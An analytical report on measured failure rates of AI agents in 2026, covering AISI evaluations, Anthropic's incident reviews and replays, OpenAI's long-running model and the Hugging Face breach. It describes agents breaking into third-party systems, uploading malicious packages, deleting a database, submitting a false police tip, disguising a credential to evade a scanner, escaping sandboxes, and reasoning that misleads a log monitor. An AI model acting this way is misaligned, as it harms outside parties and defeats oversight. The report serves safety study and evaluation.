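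A reduction to 1% or less would be a great success for most purposes, but not when the harmful action is a nuclear strike. The scenarios with no failures offer limited reassurance because, by the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. Xu and colleagues conclude that restrictions written in natural language cannot guarantee safety.

### When the task cannot be done as intended

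The models in both of those studies are several generations old. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, found related behaviour in current models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers security exercises in which an agent must break into simulated systems to find a hidden string of characters. Each exercise has rules about which systems the agent may attack and how. AISI counted an agent as cheating if it broke those rules to take a shortcut to its goal.

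All five models AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% interval for its rate is about 11% to 17.5%, so the ranking of the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. An automated monitor found the attempts and probably missed some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

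Many of these attempts would not count as harmful actions in the sense used here. AISI's definition covers both searching the internet for an answer and attacking the computer that runs the test, which is a much more serious violation. The most serious case occurred in an exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

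More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI infers that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, strongly affect how often it cheats. If so, developers have some control over the rate. But AISI adds that developers have known about such behaviour for more than a year and that removing it reliably may not be easy.

The gap between knowledge and action also appears in these runs. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether using one interface would break the rules, then chose a different forbidden action. When AISI later asked models what they had done, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have cheated more because they misunderstood the rules than because they were willing to break them. Many runs contain no reasoning that could settle this. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7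 wrote no reasoning about the forbidden action in 87% of the cases where it cheated.

In September 2026, AISI published results from simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, so one attack can affect many victims. AISI tested the model before its public release, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on out-of-scope software, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, delivered malicious code to open-source projects and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

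AISI then narrowed the instructions to allow attacks only on listed local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions cannot explain all of its behaviour. Unlike the two earlier models, which never asked for permission, Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Training a model to ask before it acts is therefore not enough if the model can treat a reply that doesn't grant permission as consent.

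OpenAI ranks the two newer models in the opposite order, because Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in its alignment evaluations. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes an OpenAI result in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

These results can all be correct, because a model can improve in one kind of situation and get worse in another. But their disagreement makes it unsafe to treat either set of tests as a measure of the model's general reliability. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, to explain which evaluations it had built after training and how one of its honeypots related to that training. It also added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across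 settings".

The harm from a given failure rate also depends on what the model can do. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model that exceeds its authority in 5% of runs becomes more dangerous if its attacks start to work, even if the 5% doesn't change.

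### Hostile input

Attackers choose the agent's situation and can try again when an attempt fails. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. A red-teaming result is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts each attacker had. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from earlier failures, which raises the chance of success. But if the model resists one type of attack completely, repeating that attack doesn't help the attacker.

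The wording of an attack can also greatly affect its success rate. In the test that Li and Zhao cite, a developer who had tried only obvious attacks, and none phrased as quality checks, could have got a much lower success rate against the same model. Finding successful attacks is also becoming easier. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These are attacks that work across many different requests.

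In some adversarial tests, researchers instruct the model to misbehave. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, but says most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the models to do so. Such tests measure what a model can do under hostile instructions, but not how often it would try without those instructions.

### Whether contrived scenarios count

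Critics object that researchers design these scenarios to produce bad behaviour. Xu and colleagues, for instance, set up the task so that the agent could not fully achieve its goal without causing harm, and then gave it bad news for up to 30 rounds. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* (April 2026) acknowledges two versions of the criticism. If researchers find a behaviour by searching for it, they don't learn how common it is in ordinary use. The behaviour may also have an innocent explanation, such as conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding.

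*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second criticism by measuring how particular features of a situation affect a model's behaviour. The researchers built 11 test environments and identified 12 features that they could switch on or off independently. Six were strategic, meaning that they would matter to a model pursuing its own goals. Examples are a threat to the model's continued operation and a conflict between its goals and those of the people in the scenario. The other six included the scenario's date and explicit instructions not to do anything that people would disapprove of. The researchers ran more than 600,000 tests on 23 models, switching the features on or off at random.

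Features that affected the clarity of the instructions and strategic features each explained roughly half of the changes in behaviour. If the models had only misunderstood their instructions, clarity should have mattered a great deal and strategic features very little. A conflict of goals multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) by about 1.5. A rate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would therefore rise to about 14%.

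Several modest pressures can have a large combined effect. If four pressures each multiply the odds of a harmful action by 1.5 and do not interact, together they multiply the odds by about 5, which would raise a rate of 1% to nearly 5%. This may partly explain why scenarios that combine many pressures produce such high rates. It also suggests that the same pressures could matter in ordinary work, where they would usually occur one or two at a time and have smaller effects.

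AISI concludes that the behaviour in earlier one-off demonstrations partly reflects genuine misalignment in those situations, but says it does not know why the features have the effects they do. For example, a conflict of goals might make a model pursue its own aims, or it might just draw the model's attention to the forbidden option. The even split between the two groups also depends on which 12 features the researchers chose.

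None of this answers the criticism about frequency, because the experiments don't measure how often each situation arises. A deployed model that behaved as Astra did in AISI's simulation would complete about 29 attacks per million runs if a similar situation arose once in 10,000 runs, and about one attack per 34 million runs if it arose once in 10 million.

How much this weakens the experiments depends on the developer's claim. A contrived scenario is poor evidence against the claim that an agent rarely causes harm in use, but even a contrived counterexample is enough to refute the claim that training has made the agent safe in every situation. Impossible tasks are also not very contrived. AISI created its unsolvable exercise by accident, and people often give software agents impossible tasks, such as fixing a fault in a system the agents have no permission to change.

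A model that recognises a simulation may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake, so an artificial setting can understate the danger as well as exaggerate it. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers this the main limitation of its Astra results, though AISI thinks it possible that the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. Some models have already gone beyond their instructions when they could reach real systems. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with live internet access. OpenAI notes that the agents in these runs had not been told how they could use that access.

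AISI also found that information from earlier incidents helped it assess a model's behaviour, and it expects to extend this approach considerably. The method works well for finding failures that resemble known ones. AISI says that finding failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open technical question.

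## Reviews of agent logs and replays of failed runs

Experiments with staged situations don't measure how often those situations arise in practice. A developer's own logs could help, because they record what agents did in the situations they actually encountered. The fullest public record of this kind comes from reviews Anthropic carried out in 2026. The company counted serious failures among a known number of runs, then restarted some of the failed runs partway through to find out why they had failed.

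### The four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes seven failed runs in four incidents. All seven runs took place in capture-the-flag exercises (break-in tests like AISI's) set within a fictional story. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner company's test environment had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

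As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in released products, but they had gone through their normal safety training, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). With the filters off and the isolation broken, that training was almost the only safeguard protecting other people's systems from the models.

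In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret and came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It broke into the company's systems each time. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

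An exercise shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours. While looking for a replacement, the model broke into an unrelated company's system, and it stopped only when it identified the company as real.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for giving up failed because of another misconfiguration, and the model tried to quit seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine, changed the settings and read one person's personal information.

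### Counting failures in the logs

Anthropic began this review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. It examined 141,006 runs of security tests in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six failed runs across three incidents.

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found a batch that its earlier search had missed. It contained the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the screen flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

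| Transcripts counted | Number | Failed runs | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security tests searched in July | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts that Claude reviewed in the wider search | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts screened in the wider search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The highest of these rates is almost 3,000 times the lowest, although the failures are nearly the same. The larger searches covered training runs, security tests, other evaluations and logs of agents working for other agents. Most of those runs probably gave the agent no chance to break into anyone's systems.

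A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had an open connection, an instruction to attack something and no legitimate way to finish its task. Anthropic does not report that number. The failure rate among these runs would be 0.1% if there were 7,000 of them and 35% if there were 20, which would lead to very different conclusions about the training.

None of the three rates describes ordinary use either. Few customers tell an agent to break into a computer, and the released products have filters that the tests lacked. But customers often give agents internet access and real permissions on purpose. Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, which seems plausible, though the counts cannot establish it.

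The count is a minimum for these logs, since any failures the searchers missed could only raise it, but it doesn't set a minimum failure rate for other runs. If a customer's agents almost never meet conditions like these, their true failure rate could be below even one in 69 million. The seven failures are also far from independent, because four came from a single exercise and all seven from one partner's test environments. With proper isolation, the same models with the same training would have had no failures to count.

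The searches may have missed failures too. The wider search began by looking for signs of internet access, so harm confined to a company's own network might never have reached the second stage. It found all four known incidents, but its designers already knew what those incidents looked like. A developer also can't rely on victims to report what the searches miss, because the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything.

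### Replaying the runs

A failed run is a single sample of what the model might have done. In a replay, researchers restart the model from a chosen point in the recorded run, sometimes after editing what it has just read, and see how often it acts the same way. This gives an estimate of the failure rate in that specific situation. Anthropic used a Claude model to simulate the responses of outside systems in the longer replays, and an automated grader to classify what the replayed model did.

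Opus 4.7 had written in its reasoning that it was dealing with a real website and real users. When the researchers paused the run and asked whether the target was a real company, it answered yes 89% of the time. But when they asked whether it had permission to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. It had assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the company's site from the exercise network.

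The researchers then added different cues to the record and measured how often the model acted against the company.

| Cue added to the record | Only read pages or data | Wrote data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| A notice from the company's system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
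| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Information about permission changed the model's behaviour a great deal, but more evidence that the company was real barely changed it, which makes sense because the model had already accepted that it was real. All the percentages are multiples of 1/48, which suggests about 48 replays per condition, so the final zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

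This result counts partly against Li and Zhao's claim that training can teach a model only surface cues about authority. Opus 4.7 did respond to a plain statement about what it was allowed to do, but a developer can't count on a stranger's server to display one when it is needed. The model's own reasoning questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. Yet when the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover such a system. Tang and colleagues found a similar gap between knowing about a risk and acting on that knowledge.

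Mythos 5 responded differently when Anthropic replayed its run from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package, and added technical evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it then acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one replay, it noted that the package index looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and carried on.

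The model did change course when the researchers inserted a blunter message stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. It never continued along its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model runs.

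This is discouraging for safety instructions given at the start of a long task. Mythos 5 could follow the rule, but a few turns of its own activity were often enough to make it stop. However, the replays start partway through a run in which the model had already left its test environment, so they may overstate how quickly an instruction loses its effect in a run that has gone well.

AISI obtained a worse result from a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a software project on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anthropic notes that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access in that test. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, the attack rate did not fall even when AISI's researchers stated explicitly that a real person was on the other side. Mythos 5 sometimes acknowledged that an action would be harmful and took it anyway.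 *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later judged the model's behaviour in this incident severe.

The research model probably stopped by luck. It had seemed the most reassuring of the four because it stopped without prompting, but when Anthropic restarted the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each block of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about two thirds of runs would stop within 200 actions. But if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, many runs might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

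Giving the research model an easy way to quit made far more difference. The researchers told it that if its environment had failed, it could end the task with a specific command and a valid justification, without penalty. In every replay from the point where it discovered that its target had gone, the model then abandoned the task within four turns. The Opus 4.6 run suggests the same remedy, since that model had tried to quit before it attacked anyone. Adding a working exit command takes very little work compared with retraining a model, but it helps only if the model detects that the task has become impossible.

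### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had some good reasons for this view, since the prompts had given the models false information about their environment, and capture-the-flag exercises are designed to instruct participants to attack. Such exercises also often contain realistic details, so a target's realism is weak evidence that it is real. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three involved, was the one that stopped.

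Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Recklessness means persisting with a task even when this could cause harm.

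The most striking evidence of bias comes from Mythos 5. The researchers separately showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as real, whereas during the run the model had clearly labelled the incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

This comparison somewhat overstates the bias, because the fresh copies saw the results without the earlier context, including the assurance that there was no internet access. A model given that assurance has a legitimate reason to interpret realistic details differently. But the false assurance cannot easily explain why the model's answers changed later. When the researchers paused the run shortly after the model had committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems up to about 88% of the time.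 About 180 actions later, it did so only about 15% of the time, although evidence that the internet was real had kept accumulating.

Mythos 5 also gave inconsistent answers about harm. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. In 56% of the cases where it conceded some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to saying it was certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%.

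Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations for doubts it had not written down. The automated tool translated an internal signal as something like "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can invent explanations. A stronger finding is that better evidence changed what the model said but not what it did, since this does not depend on a theory of what the model believes.

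Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model was pursuing a goal beyond its task, coordinating with other models or hiding what it had done. This is reassuring about scheming but less so about rare harmful actions, because an agent can delete a stranger's data while pursuing only its assigned exercise.

Biased reasoning also makes logs harder to review. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that checks transcripts of finished runs for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The monitor would have caught the research model's incident, but probably only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused. A reviewer who reads an agent's reasoning may therefore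 miss the failures that biased reasoning caused.

### Two versions of Mythos 5

Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of these incidents, and had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. The audits also seem to have been insensitive to differences in safety, because when Anthropic compared the released version of Mythos 5 with one that was probably safer, the two versions' test results barely differed.

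Anthropic had trained two versions. The first included early forms of the impossible-task environments that reward a model for accepting failure. The second left these out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second did slightly worse in the alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the environments made models lazy.

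The company now calls this a mistake. To check, it resumed training from a checkpoint midway through the training of Mythos 5, using a more diverse set of alignment environments. It scored the models from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the retrained version about 2.8.

This is good evidence that behavioural training affects the kind of reasoning that preceded the incidents. It is also a warning about how developers choose between models. If a training change makes a model worse only in situations the tests omit, even a small preference for speed or convenience will decide which model developers choose.

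Anthropic did not find a single root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in a few per cent of training episodes but did not become more common as training went on, so the company doubts that training directly rewarded them. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest conduct by saying, correctly, that a website or application was simulated. A model trained mostly in simulations may learn that harmful actions there have no consequences. It may also learn to assume that it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure, an assumption that was false in the incidents.

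### Rebuilding the incidents

When researchers replay a failed run on a different model, that model starts partway through another model's run, so the replay provides little evidence about whether it would have ended up in the same situation by itself. Anthropic therefore also recreated the situation from the beginning in a simulation. Each model received a security exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. An automated auditor simulated the internet and adapted the scenario during the run.

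This test produced the 82% figure for Mythos 5 in the opening section. Across 150 runs, Claude Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Severe harm here meant faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Both newer models are clearly better than Mythos 5, but a model that does one of these things in nearly a third of runs is far from reliable. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had lower rates, at 21% and 22%.

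Anthropic's caveats about the Mythos 5 figure, which concern the auditor's influence and the unknown frequency of such conditions, apply to all these rates. In every run with severe harm, the model had said that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 called the whole environment fake in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it accepted the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Everything the model called fake was fake, because Anthropic had simulated the entire situation. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that would hold back in the real world from one that finds a reason to call the real world a simulation, as Mythos 5 had already done.

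Anthropic built two other scenarios. One was a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face. No released model carried out the simulated attack, but the model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did. The other consisted of ordinary coding and data tasks that an agent could finish only by probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In its summary, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst performer in all its reconstructions, but by its own figures the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary more often, in 70% of runs.

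The rates depend heavily on the situation. Mythos 5.1 had a perfect record on the coding tasks but caused severe harm in a third of the security exercises. Opus 5 varied even more when Anthropic inserted it into the original runs just before a harmful step. It declined to take the next step every time in the Mythos 5 run, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 run and almost never in the research model's run. These replays measured a single turn and gave Opus 5 a history that another model had written, so they don't predict how it would act in its own runs. But they show that a good score in one situation implies little about the next, even when both involve the same kind of exercise.

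Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the sandbox boundary in September's coding tasks, but it did cross it in a later test. In November, Anthropic reported results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and the new Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

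The fall from 39% to 3.1% across three models in a few months is a large improvement. However, Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Some of the improvement could come from the models recognising the test, as with OpenAI's anti-scheming training.

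### The October review

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) extended the review beyond security exercises and described four further kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the four earlier incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact.

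The best-known case is a false tip to the police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, it filled in the tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe any suspect.

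The model's instructions prohibited steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic tentatively believes the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and nobody acted on it. The department still objected to an AI system presenting invented information as a witness's account of a homicide, and said it was unacceptable that Anthropic took more than two months to tell the city.

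Several other cases look more like clumsiness than recklessness. In one test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that Claude agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, and that the department processed none of them.

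In other cases, the model found a way round an obstacle. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there so that it could finish its calculations. While an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 internally, the model queried a database without paying, using a token that a state agency's dashboard gives to any visitor. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in the review as persistence: the model works around a restriction when it cannot finish its task as given. This resembles the recklessness in the security incidents, but the stakes were lower and the model had not been told to attack anything.

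The review also shows how much a count of failures depends on the severity threshold the reviewers choose. Anthropic had reported that the search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity, and nothing in the October review contradicts that. But according to the police department, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 19 days after publishing the results of that search. It would have been wrong to conclude from "four incidents in 481 million transcripts" that the models otherwise behaved well.

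Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access across its internal evaluations, among other restrictions. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that the company also tested new blocking tools against the reported cases, and that the tools stopped all of them. Blocking known cases is the least one would expect, and it does not show how the tools would handle new ones. Anthropic is also removing training environments that reward a model for getting around tool restrictions, and extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use. It says that alignment training alone may not be enough to prevent unintended actions.

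### Outside checks

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, ran most of the tests and searched the logs. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can analyse it, and outsiders have confirmed at least one part of its account. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) describes how a member of an online group that tracks AI agents independently identified the package that the model had uploaded. The counts are much harder to check, because nobody outside Anthropic can search the 481 million transcripts without its permission.

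METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November. Two of its other publications from the autumn are easy to mistake for those findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's August report and did not examine the incident logs. METR's November report is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that it is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

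## Incident reports from tests and ordinary use

In its reviews, Anthropic searched a large body of logs for failures. Most incident reports instead start from a known failure and describe what led to it. They rarely give a failure rate, but they record details that a rate leaves out, such as the agent's instructions, what it had access to and who noticed the problem.

### A deleted database

The deleted production database that Lambert describes belonged to PocketOS, a small firm whose software runs bookings and payments for car-rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The account of what the agent did comes from an X post by the firm's founder, Jer Crane. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a staging environment,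 a copy of the system meant for testing, when it came across a credential that didn't match.

The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold the live database and the backups. Crane says the agent also broke safety rules in its instructions, and he concludes in the Indian Express article *‘No warning, no confirmation’* that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

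A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that the permissions were at fault, not the AI. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains, but Railway gave every token full permissions, including deletion. Railway also required no confirmation for API requests and stored the backups with the data, and nobody had set up Cursor to wait for human approval before an irreversible step. The commentary says a hurried contractor with the same access might have done the same. Crane largely agrees. He blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards for them.

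The token's permissions allowed one bad call to destroy everything, but they don't explain why the agent made the call when it could have reported the mismatch and stopped. If the token had covered only web domains, the same call would have returned an error. Either better conduct or narrower permissions would have saved the database, but only narrower permissions would also have stopped another agent that made a similar guess.

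Early reports said that PocketOS had restored only a partial backup, with large gaps. Railway later recovered the data, after an outage that lasted more than 30 hours, according to Mondaq. Railway also acknowledged that its systems were inconsistent, because a person who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while the same request from a program took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. The delay gives the owner two days to notice a deletion, but it doesn't make an agent less likely to request one.

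### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI gives two main examples of what its staff saw before they paused the long-running model in 2026. In the first, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked outside access, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

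In the second example, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner recognised a credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential to get past it. The model told the user what it was doing and why. The scanner checked one action at a time, and each new step looked acceptable by itself.

OpenAI wrote new evaluations based on these failures and retrained the model. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which is consistent with the replays in which Mythos 5 stopped following a reminder after a few turns. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case,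 the model tried to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, which had no effect only because it timed out.

OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since. It published that report on 20 July, the same day its investigators found evidence that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation might have been responsible for the attack on Hugging Face more than a week earlier. The two findings concern different runs, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much "we have not observed" depends on what the company was monitoring. OpenAI is the only source for the circumvention case, and it does not report how many runs the model completed without trouble.

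### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, were supposed to be doing security exercises from a set called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that the agent could use no other route. About 95% of the agents involved ran a very persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity filters switched off.

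ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into through the given flaw, and a technical report from OpenAI in August 2026 says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Stuck agents began to probe one of the few services they could reach, an internal store of software packages. They found that they could use it to leave messages for one another and to get onto the internet.

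Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to calculate the hidden string for any exercise. They didn't submit it, because they believed the scorer would check their logs and reject an answer obtained this way. OpenAI's scorer did not check logs, so submitting the string would have worked. The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the check they expected, which led them to Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

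METR found strong evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Some expressed ethical doubts, but these very rarely changed what they did. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. In the opening section's terms, this is a conditional failure rate above 90% in a situation that no test set contained. The agents influenced one another, though, so they can't be treated as 533 independent trials.

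Investigators agree less about the motive. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had wanted answers to the benchmark, and OpenAI's August report still says they were looking for solutions online. METR concluded that most of them mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. It had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers, and they found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. METR says that the two motives are hard to separate and that it had no time to check the classifications closely.

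The sandbox failed because the agents could exploit the package store, which many research workloads accessed with a shared credential. OpenAI's staff also had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym evaluation, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. After the agents' activity brought down the package store on 4 July, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face was the first to make the attack public, on 16 July, and The Record's *OpenAI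 models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible.

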